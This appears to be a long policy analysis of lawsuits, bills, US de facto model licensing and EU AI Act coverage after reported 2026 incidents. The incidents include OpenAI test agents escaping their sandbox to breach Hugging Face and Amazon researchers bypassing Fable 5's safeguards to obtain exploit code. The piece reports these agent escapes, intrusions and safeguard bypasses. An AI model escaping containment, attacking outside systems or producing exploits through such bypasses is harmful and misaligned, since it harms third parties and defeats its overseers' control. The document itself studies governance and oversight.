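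Product liability fits the Hugging Face attack less well, because it was designed for people hurt by defective goods that somebody sold. Hugging Face was not using an OpenAI product when the agents attacked it, and the model that carried out most of the attack was never for sale. The other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was a commercial product, but in the test it lacked safeguards that customers' versions had. Product liability fits claims over ChatGPT better. Florida's suit against OpenAI, which followed a review of the chat logs of the man accused of a fatal shooting at Florida State University, includes claims of design defect and failure to warn.

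Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. Courts would not have to judge which precautions are reasonable, something few people outside the companies know. Ohm urged lawmakers to consider the rule for agents that cause physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. The Hugging Face breach caused no injury and probably did not damage critical infrastructure, so OpenAI would owe nothing under his version. Hawley's wording, "if you break it, you pay for it", would cover the breach. But the payment would be small, because strict liability covers only actual damage, not what the agents might have done. If the main worry about the breach is what more capable agents could do next time, compensation is a weak deterrent.

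### The states sue

California Attorney General Bonta makes two claims against OpenAI in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November. The first is that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly by assuring the public that it tested models under strict control when it did not. The second is that its testing is a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that interferes with a whole community. A state can sue without having been hacked itself, and over danger as well as damage. The title page cites these two general laws, not SB 53, the statute that California wrote for frontier AI.

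The deception claim looks stronger than the nuisance claim. Bonta would need to compare OpenAI's statements with its practice, and the company has already published much of the evidence about its practice. He would not have to prove that anyone intended a hack. The nuisance claim is harder to support because the breach directly affected one company. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, California argues that other incidents show a continuing threat to anyone with a computer on the internet, and that this potential harm outweighs the social value of unsafe testing.

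The complaint alleges that an agent in a training run escaped its sandbox and reached an outside chatbot on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened. If this account is accurate, it helps the state argue that a court should supervise the repairs OpenAI says it is already making.

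OpenAI objects that California is singling out one company for a problem that all the big AI developers have found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Other companies' models have also broken into outside systems. That might help OpenAI argue that its precautions were normal for the industry, but it would not rebut the charge that OpenAI misled people about those precautions.

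California is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted each of the 80 losses of control alleged in the complaint as one violation, the penalties would total $400,000, less than OpenAI was spending per day to search its records for misbehaviour. The total might be far larger if the court counted violations another way, such as by the number of people misled. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state is also asking for OpenAI's profits from the alleged misconduct and for changes to its business practices. Either would probably matter more to the company than the penalties.

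Florida's request is the most drastic. Attorney General James Uthmeier asked a state court to stop OpenAI from developing any new model without independent safeguards and approval while his ChatGPT case continues. He cited executives' own calls for regulation, writing that they had "asked the government to tie them to the mast", according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI, which had paused training of its most capable models three days earlier, replied that rules should cover the whole industry. Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI* notes that the injunction provision Uthmeier cited is effective "throughout the state", so it may not cover research done elsewhere.

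Florida's original suit concerns a launch, because it accuses OpenAI of releasing and promoting ChatGPT while concealing its risks. Eight states brought similar consumer protection claims in October. These cases are about what a chatbot says to children and vulnerable adults, whereas the suits over autonomous agents concern testing. The model chiefly responsible for the best-known incident was never launched.

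### The bills in Congress

Representatives introduced two relevant bills on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach. Their sponsors cited the summer's incidents in support, but at least one bill, the FRONTIER Act from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, grew out of a draft the pair had published in June.

The FRONTIER Act would require risk-management plans, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that vary by the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. The main dispute is over state laws, because the bill as introduced would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in the same areas. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a new version that would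 allow stricter state laws, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported ten days later that the full text was still not public.

The AI Kill Switch Act, from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems. The Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident, and companies that defied an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day. The bill's definitions would exclude the breach by OpenAI's agents that its sponsors cited. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill applies to systems a company offers to others, and to incidents outside "structured testing". OpenAI's agents were in a structured test, and most were running on a model the company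 did not offer to anyone. The bill also covers only systems that earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Read literally, that could exempt a new model in the months after its launch, when journalists and officials pay it the most attention.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further, announcing a bill to ban "superintelligent AI" and pause advanced development until a federal regulator has written safety rules. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that no AI bill had reached the House floor as of mid-September, although 11 had cleared committee over the summer. The Kill Switch Act was still in committee in late November, and Lieu wanted it passed before the new Congress met in January.

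### What the inquiries had produced by December 2026

OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and the public learned this from the complaint. By then OpenAI had publicly reported 27 such cases, according to the state. Bonta's office called the 80 "cyber incidents", but the complaint says only that OpenAI lost control, which can happen without harm to anyone outside the company, so the figure is not a count of successful attacks.

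If California's complaint is right, even the subpoena produced little detail. It describes OpenAI's response as "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively, which outsiders can't verify without seeing the correspondence. The number came from an office with subpoena power, however, and the congressional letters do not seem to have obtained anything comparable.

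No court had ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law over the breach, and Congress had passed none of the bills. Congressional inquiries will have more force after 3 January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers and gain subpoena power (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). Senator Ed Markey joked that it would take new forests to print all the subpoenas (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). A committee can subpoena Altman without the president's signature. The law firm Crowell & Moring also expects a push for frontier safety laws, but calls their scope and timing uncertain because a Republican remains in the White House (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

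## Voluntary review or licensing in the United States

In June 2026, while Congress was still debating its bills, the Trump administration took one company's strongest models off the market and limited the release of another's. Only days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order that disclaimed any licensing requirement. Several lawyers and journalists concluded that the United States nevertheless had a licensing system.

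### The parts of a licence

People need a licence before they may drive. A law gives an authority the power to grant it, the authority publishes the requirements, and a court can punish anyone who drives without one. Pre-release review, in which a government or other outside body examines a model before launch, is weaker than a licence because the company may launch the model even if the examiners object. Under de facto licensing, companies in practice need the government's permission to release a model, though no law requires it.

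An informal review system can be harder on a company than a formal one. If the company is refused permission, it may not know what to fix, and if it gets permission, it may not be able to rely on it the following week.

### Executive Order 14409

Trump had revoked President Biden's order on AI safety and spent 2025 keeping the federal government out of the industry. But Mythos Preview prompted officials to brief the big developers on a plan to examine models before release, and an early draft would have made the examination mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. A later draft gave the government 90 days with each model.

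Trump was due to sign the executive order on 21 May but called off the signing hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, as the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) recounts. Binary Breakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026) quotes him explaining that he did not want to do anything "to get in the way of that lead". He signed a weaker version in private on 2 June.

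The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) directs officials to create a classified benchmark of hacking ability and a voluntary framework for developers within 60 days. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses the benchmark to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". Under the framework, developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who get early access.

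Under the order, the 30 days come before the developer releases the model to the trusted partners, although many news reports described them as coming before public release. The order does not limit how long the partners have exclusive access, so the public could wait much longer than a month.

The disclaimer is also narrow. Section 3(c) provides that nothing in that section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". It does not stop a department from requiring permission under another law, and section 5 expressly preserves departments' existing powers. The Congressional Research Service, which advises legislators, judged that the order stops short of licensing, and warned of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part (*Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). The law firm Ropes & Gray put more emphasis on the review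 process, describing the order as voluntary in form but creating a review window that the government manages (*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026)).

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic launched Fable 5 for the general public and the less restricted Mythos 5 for vetted organisations. British and American government testers had examined Fable 5's safeguards before the launch.

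Researchers at Amazon then reported a way around those safeguards. They had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Officials learned of the report and contacted Anthropic. One official said the administration had tried and failed to get the company to pause the release, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. Another told Politico that what followed was "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", according to the Atlantic Council, a think tank. Anthropic's public account does not mention such appeals.

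Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5.21pm on Friday 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter barred every foreign national from both models, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic reportedly had 90 minutes to comply. It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

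Anthropic objected that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that other companies' models could find the same flaws. It later tested eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, on the one flaw for which Fable 5 had written attack code, and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that all eight could do the same. Anthropic had an interest in making this argument, but outsiders agreed. On 14 June, a group led by Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross in an open letter to lift the order. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reported more than 40 signatories that evening, and SC Media's *100 plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* later reported more than 100.

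The signatories argued that such models are good at finding flaws, but not uniquely so, and that withdrawing them hurts defenders more than attackers. Some of the signatories run security companies that benefit from having the best tools. The Amazon report was not public, so many of them were probably judging it from descriptions. Even so, the letter is better evidence than Anthropic's word, because it came from people who would have to deal with the attacks if they were wrong.

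On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected organisations, more than 100 of them according to Zvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5*. Fable 5 remained unavailable, so the version with fewer safeguards came back first. That order makes sense if officials cared mainly about who could use the model. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

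The return had conditions. According to the Atlantic Council, Lutnick wrote in the letter lifting the controls that Anthropic had agreed to look actively for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity, and that Mythos 5 would go only to approved American organisations. Anthropic also added a filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but interrupts more harmless programming work. It promised government testers earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with staff and computing power to help test them.

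Anthropic presents these promises as an extension of existing cooperation, and some of them are. But it negotiated them while its main product was off the market, so they are weak evidence of what a company would promise voluntarily. Anthropic also reports that Commerce's researchers judged both the old and the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". If that is a fair summary, the department's experts did not share the alarm that led to its order.

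### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

On 26 June, before the restrictions on Anthropic had ended, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 would go first to a small group of partners approved by the administration. Officials had asked for this without issuing a public order. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), summarising a Politico story, quotes Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser, complaining of an "almost complete moratorium on new releases". That was an exaggeration, since Anthropic launched the less powerful Claude Sonnet 5 within days. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July after working with the government. Google said later that month that it had also given the government early access to a new model, 3.5 Flash Cyber.

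Officials finished the framework around 1 August and went through it with selected companies on 4 August, but did not publish it. People briefed on the meetings described its contents to the press. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a national security risk, but does not define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. During the 30-day review, the model stays in a high-security environment, the developer logs everyone who uses it, and the developer's employees have limited access. Officials from several parts of the administration take part, and no single office is in charge.

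Officials also encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the planned release. This makes sense for testing a product's safeguards, but it would miss research models like the one behind most of the Hugging Face breach.

The advocacy group Protect Democracy requested the framework's text under the Freedom of Information Act and sued for it on 1 September. Two weeks later the government released 132 pages, nearly all of them blacked out, as screenshots in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) show. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what remained unknown, including which models it covers.

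Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 the following month, and OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. If the leaked description is right, the framework covers the strongest of these models. No public order like the one in June appears to have followed their release. Without the framework's text, outsiders cannot tell what the government was entitled to ask of either company, or whether officials had the models for the full 30 days, demanded changes or chose the early customers.

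Companies planning a launch had better reason to watch the Commerce Department than Trump's statements, which would not have helped them. In May he backed away from a voluntary review because it might slow the industry. Three weeks later his Commerce Department did something far more disruptive. By mid-September he had called warnings about AI a "hoax" and was, in Marcus's description, loudly opposing regulation while his officials ran a secret regulatory framework.

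### The argument that this is licensing

Transformer declared the day after the suspension that developers now needed the government's permission to release a frontier model. By the end of the month, Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, had drawn the same conclusion from GPT-5.6, and Conner used the same phrase in October. Their reasoning comes down to something like this:

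1. In June the government kept the strongest new models of two leading companies from the general public until it was satisfied.
2. It could do the same to any American developer at short notice.
3. A prudent developer will therefore get the government's agreement before launching.
4. If developers need that agreement, they need a licence in practice, whatever the order disclaims.

Developers can decline the review, and the order contains no penalty for doing so. But Anthropic had cooperated with government testers before launching Fable 5 and still lost the model three days later. CEPA, another think tank, concluded from this that "voluntary" frameworks may in practice depend on coercive tools. Companies seem to have understood this. An adviser to several big developers told Politico that the companies were "walking on eggshells" and were wary even of asking the White House for clearer rules,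 in case it responded with export controls.

The critics have good evidence that companies were afraid, but less evidence that refusing the review would lead to punishment. No developer is known to have openly declined the review and launched anyway, which would be the clearest test.

Defenders of the administration can also argue that the June order was a single emergency measure, prompted by a specific report about a specific model. The restriction on GPT-5.6 counts against this, because no one had publicly reported a similar weakness in OpenAI's model. Lee had wondered whether the government was singling out Anthropic, and concluded from the restriction that it was not. But both cases fall within three weeks, before the framework existed, and Commerce does not appear to have issued another such order since. "Licensing" describes late June well, but whether it describes November depends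 on a document that the public has not seen.

Loveless, an export lawyer, sets out a more legal objection in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, which is that nothing new happened because export law already existed. Export controls have always covered software and other intangible technology, and they are meant for technology with both civilian and military uses, such as a model that can find security holes.

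This objection supports the critics' case more than it weakens it, because export control is a licensing system. According to the Harvard Law Review blog, Commerce used an "is informed" notice, by which the department tells a company that it needs a licence for a particular item. For 18 days, Anthropic therefore needed a licence to serve foreign users. The notice did not mention Americans, so only its effect on them was informal. Peter Swire, a legal scholar, told Scientific American that the administration's "real goal was to block use by everyone, Americans included".

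It is also unclear whether export law applies when someone abroad queries a model on an American server, since the company may not have exported anything by returning an answer. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) called the legal authority "plausible". The Atlantic Council considers it a poor fit because export controls normally target a defined use, such as building a weapon, and do not take a whole service offline. Anthropic complied and negotiated instead of asking a court to decide.

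The four parts of a licence were present to different degrees in each case:

| Part of a licence | Framework under the June order | Commerce's notice to Anthropic | Limits on GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior permission | Not formally | Yes, to serve foreign nationals | Yes in practice, for early customers |
| Legal basis | Executive order only | Export law, though its reach is disputed | None made public |
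| Published criteria | No | No | No |
| Penalty for going ahead | None in the order | Civil and criminal penalties under export law | None stated, but export controls were a visible threat |

The critics are therefore right about June, although Anthropic's case was partly licensing in the ordinary legal sense. The claim that a permanent system has existed since August is plausible but unproven. There are no published criteria in any of the three cases, and most of the criticism concerns their absence.

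### Objections to unpublished rules

Many of the critics want the government to be able to stop a dangerous launch. Anthropic said the same on the night of the suspension, but asked for a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A writer in Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, who had backed every serious attempt to make AI oversight reviewable, complained that the administration had used its fastest and least accountable tool. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises Rozenshtein's similar point that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent rules for when to use it.

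Unpublished rules make favouritism easier to practise and harder to detect. When Trump signed the June order, Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that a government role in choosing early customers could be used against companies in conflict with the administration. Anthropic was already one of them. In March the Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk, a term usually reserved for foreign adversaries, and the company had sued. There is no direct evidence that Commerce was retaliating, and its restriction of OpenAI's model soon afterwards suggests its concern was not limited to Anthropic. But without a published standard, nobody can check whether Commerce would have treated a favoured company the same way.

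Secrecy may also help the largest developers. In September, more than 25 organisations from left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports their argument that big companies know the rules and everyone else doesn't. Forlini's sources said that some smaller companies did attend the August meeting, so access didn't depend only on size. Smaller developers may never build a model that the framework covers, and the disadvantage is greatest for one that is approaching the threshold without knowing where it is.

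Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) also argues that each model review applies rules that nobody can examine until it is too late to matter. In the meantime, it argues, investors, outside evaluators and state legislators writing their own AI laws have to make decisions.

### The case for speed and secrecy

The administration's defenders can reply that dangerous techniques spread faster than agencies write rules. If users discover how to make a widely available model plan cyberattacks, attackers can use the technique throughout a month of public consultation. Anthropic says Fable 5 had reached hundreds of millions of people. On the evening of 12 June, officials had a report from a respected company, and by their account the developer would not pause. They could not know how serious the weakness was until someone tested it properly.

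That is a good argument for being able to act within hours, but it does not explain why the order had no expiry date or why Anthropic received no written account of the problem. According to Anthropic, reviewing the evidence and building a fix took two weeks of joint work, but the comparison with other models, which weakened the case for alarm, was available on the first night.

Secrecy is also useful, because if the NSA published its benchmark, a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold, and hostile governments would learn which abilities worry American officials most. The review window is partly a security measure too. The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026) points out that it gives institutions time to repair their systems before attackers get the model, but also raises the concern that it gives China time to catch up.

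These reasons apply to the benchmark, which the order classifies, but not to the framework, which it leaves unclassified. In an Axios report quoted by Protect Democracy, a White House official explained the decision not to publish by saying that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Keeping the framework from Congress and the public protects very little, because officials had already shown it to the companies with the strongest motive to exploit any gaps in it.

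### Proposed reforms

The Atlantic Council's proposal is the most detailed. The Commerce Department would publish criteria for restricting a launched model, and Congress would then write them into law. The criteria would define which abilities trigger a review, how serious a weakness must be to count as an emergency, how much notice a company gets and how it can appeal. Technical details of the benchmark could stay secret.

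The proposal would also separate testing from enforcement. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department body that already tests frontier models by agreement with developers, would examine the models. The department's export-control bureau could act only on the center's written finding. The proposal acknowledges that companies may stop sharing information with testers if it can lead to a ban, and recommends that the thresholds for review not depend on what companies volunteer. It also notes that the center is underfunded and has no confirmed director.

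Finally, the government could suspend a widely used model only after a written finding of broad, ongoing harm. Congressional committees would receive the finding within 48 hours, and the order would lapse after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence. Fable 5 would have stayed online under this rule. But the rule might also protect a model with a truly dangerous weakness that nobody had yet exploited, because there would be no ongoing harm to find. Senator Warren raised the same problem with requiring bank examiners to show that damage is "likely".

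A measure of severity could replace the requirement of actual harm. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a method of bypassing safeguards on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. The Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion if weaker models could do the same work. Companies should not be the only ones to set or apply the scale, since a low score keeps their products on sale. A government tester could use it to justify stopping a dangerous model before anyone was hurt.

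The government could also respond with something milder than a shutdown. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the government lacks proportionate remedies and so resorts to emergency controls and private pressure. The eventual remedy for Fable 5 was a better filter, which the government could have ordered Anthropic to build by a deadline while the model stayed online.

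## Whether European and international rules reach a model before launch

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lets officials take an AI model off the market. It is the kind of published law that critics said the United States lacked. But the Act is largely a product law, and a model still in testing isn't yet a product, so it is unclear whether the Act applies when such a model breaks into somebody's computers.

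### Placing on the market

Most European product rules apply once a manufacturer places a product on the market, which means making it available in the EU for the first time. They cover a toaster that catches fire in a shop, but not one that does so in the manufacturer's laboratory. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) points out that the AI Act takes a similar approach, treating AI as a product and regulating its safety.

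According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company can place a model on the market by offering it online, as a download or inside an application. Internal use also counts if the company needs it to provide a product or service to others, or if it affects the rights of people in the EU.

An autonomous agent can get onto the internet during testing, as OpenAI's did, and harm people who have never bought anything from its developer. The comparison with toasters therefore fails, because a toaster that catches fire during a test stays in the laboratory.

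### What the AI Office can do

The Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, and the Commission can add other models. The company must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists loss of control and cyberattacks among the risks companies must address.

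A company must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the computing threshold. The company can learn this during training, so officials may hear of a model long before its launch. But the Commission elsewhere describes the notice as covering models "to be placed on the EU market", so a company that meant to keep a model in-house could argue that it owes no notice.

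These duties have applied since August 2025, but the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. It can require the company to reduce a risk and, in extreme cases, to restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it from sale or recall it. A recall, which also covers copies customers already have, is easy when the model runs on the company's own servers but close to impossible once thousands of people have downloaded it. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

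The office has few people to use these powers. According to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026), its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began. Access to models may also depend on the US. Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?* (2026) reports that the American government had restricted distribution of Anthropic's Mythos abroad, and that the EU's cybersecurity agency needed months of negotiation before it could test the model. An unnamed European official thought this could happen again. The Commission is building its own secure test environments, but these will be of little use if it cannot obtain the models.

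### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests in late August. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said they went to more than 30 companies and concerned safety and copyright, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). But according to Mondaq, the figure of 30 counts only the copyright requests, which went to companies that had not published summaries of their training data. If so, far fewer companies may have had to answer questions about safety.

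The safety requests covered how companies protect their models from security threats, monitor them after release and let independent outsiders test them. None specifically concerned how a company isolates a model under test, though the question about security threats might cover it. In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received requests, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

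Commission officials said in late July that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about that month's incidents before announcing them, Știrile ProTV's *UE a discutat cu OpenAI şi Anthropic după incidentele cibernetice* reports. In September a Commission spokesman said it was high time that companies got their most advanced models under control, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Regnier later assured Europeans that they could feel safe because the EU had put guardrails in place, but OpenAI's missing report on the RubyGems incident weakens that assurance.

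The Commission does not appear to have fined anyone or opened a formal investigation over the break-ins. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* explains that the AI Office prefers to talk to companies first and use its formal powers if that fails. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) quotes Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigned for early enforcement, who expected the first three to six months to "set the tone for years". The article also describes a reason for officials to hesitate. When the EU announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and threatened that the EU would pay "a very big price".

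### The dispute over unreleased models

The Commission told Soares that companies must assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's life, "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Its guidelines define the life cycle the same way. The law firm Freshfields traces the duty to two of the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede the binding articles. Regnier gave a narrower account in October, saying that the Act can apply to any provider from the testing phase if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market, for example through a cyberattack.

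Several members of the European Parliament read the law differently, including Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act. They say the Act covers neither research and development nor testing, and leaves Europeans at the mercy of "dangerous experiments". Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to models in testing, because the Act is "product legislation".

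The doubters' best argument is that Article 2(8) of the Act excludes "any research, testing or development activity" that happens before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

These provisions can be reconciled with the Commission's statement about training. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) distinguishes which models the Act covers from what a company must do before releasing a covered model. If a company launches a model in 2027, it must have managed the model's risks since training began in 2026. But if it never launches the model, it may never have had those duties. On this reading, the Commission's statement is correct for models that eventually go on sale but may not hold for others.

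Article 2(8) also keeps "testing in real world conditions" within the Act's scope. The Commission could argue that an agent on the open internet is in the real world, whatever its developer intended. However, the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation, and an escape hardly fits that definition.

A more promising route is internal deployment. The argument by Pistillo, who works at Apollo Research, has three steps:

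1. A company can put an AI system "into service" by supplying it for its own use in the EU, without selling it to anyone.
2. Models used inside a company usually work as part of a larger system, such as a coding agent with access to files and tools.
3. Under Recital 97, a company that builds its own model into such a system, and puts the system into service, has also placed the model on the market.

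The same recital weakens the argument, because it exempts a model used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Article 2(6) also exempts systems that a company develops and uses only for scientific research. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) argues that this second exemption is narrow, because the Act treats research aimed at a product differently from science. Even on that reading, experiments and training before any deployment remain outside the law. The argument is therefore strongest when a company's staff are already using the model for ordinary work.

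Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, likewise warns companies not to assume that the Act does not cover a model just because they keep it in-house. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, so they cannot settle the matter. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, and for that to happen, a company would probably have to challenge a decision made against it.

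### Two invented cases

Suppose an American company that already sells other models in the EU is testing a model it has not launched, on servers in the United States. During a security exercise, the model escapes, breaks into a Dutch bookshop's website and copies customers' addresses.

In the Commission's view, the company has had duties since training began, and an attack on a European shop plainly affects the internal market. Doubters would say the AI Act does not apply because this was a test before launch. On Apollo's reading, the answer could depend on whether engineers in the company's Dublin office, for example, had been using the model as a coding assistant, even though that use had nothing to do with the break-in. The Commission could also point out that copying the addresses affected customers' rights, but it would have to persuade a court that a security exercise is the kind of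 internal use its guidelines cover.

Now suppose the model had been on sale in the EU for six months when the same thing happened in an internal test. Both sides should agree that the Act covers it, because the exclusion for testing ends when a model reaches the market. According to PPC Land, the Commission's guidelines treat all later development by the same company as part of one model's life. Under those guidelines, the company could not successfully argue that the version it tested, with its safeguards switched off, was a different model from the one it sells.

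| Question | Model never launched | Model already on sale |
|---|---|---|
| Does the Act apply, according to the Commission? | Yes | Yes |
| Does it apply, according to the doubters? | No | Yes |
| Does it apply, according to Apollo? | Only if the company was also using the model for its own work | Yes |
| Could the AI Office restrict, withdraw or recall the model? | There is nothing on sale to remove | Yes, but internal tests could continue |

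The doubters' interpretation of the first case is better if the company had used the model only in tests. The Commission's position makes more sense as policy, because the bookshop suffers the same harm either way, but it is hard to reconcile with the exclusion for testing in the text. The Hugging Face breach involved both a commercial model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and an internal model that played the larger part. The law is clearer for the commercial model.

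Even if the Commission is right about an unlaunched model, its most drastic powers are useless against one, because taking a model off sale would not stop the next test. It could still demand information or impose a fine. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that regulators might restrict a model's internet access until the company fixes the problem, which would help in both cases. Pandit also warned that a company can say it has shut one model down and is using another.

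The doubters' reading creates a bad incentive. Virkkunen said in October that a company that calls its system very dangerous should not put it on the market. Under that reading, a company that followed her advice but kept testing the system might escape the Act altogether.

The bookshop would get no compensation from a fine under the AI Act. The Commission withdrew a proposed AI Liability Directive and, according to Soares (2026) in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*, defended that decision in October after lawmakers asked to revive the directive. Under the existing Product Liability Directive, according to Gori, a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against its will. European data protection law might offer more, because the stolen addresses are personal data and the law applies whether or not a model has launched.

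### Proposals and promises outside the EU

Toh (2026), writing for the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards must cover risky uses of advanced models inside companies as well as public releases. This matters because a model used internally may have fewer safeguards and more access to sensitive systems than the version customers get. Mackenzie Arnold of the legal research group LawAI similarly wants compulsory incident reports and more visibility into internal deployment. These are recommendations, but California's SB 53 is already binding. It explicitly mentions internal use, whereas the AI Act does not.

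China's economic planning agency said on 3 November that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). The standards will reach a model before launch only if they define the life cycle to include development and testing, as the term normally would. China would also have to make the standards compulsory for them to bind companies.

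Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents. An alert about an escaped research model would be valuable, but the Call has no deadlines or common risk limits. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not Google or Meta, whose models had also broken into other companies' systems during tests.

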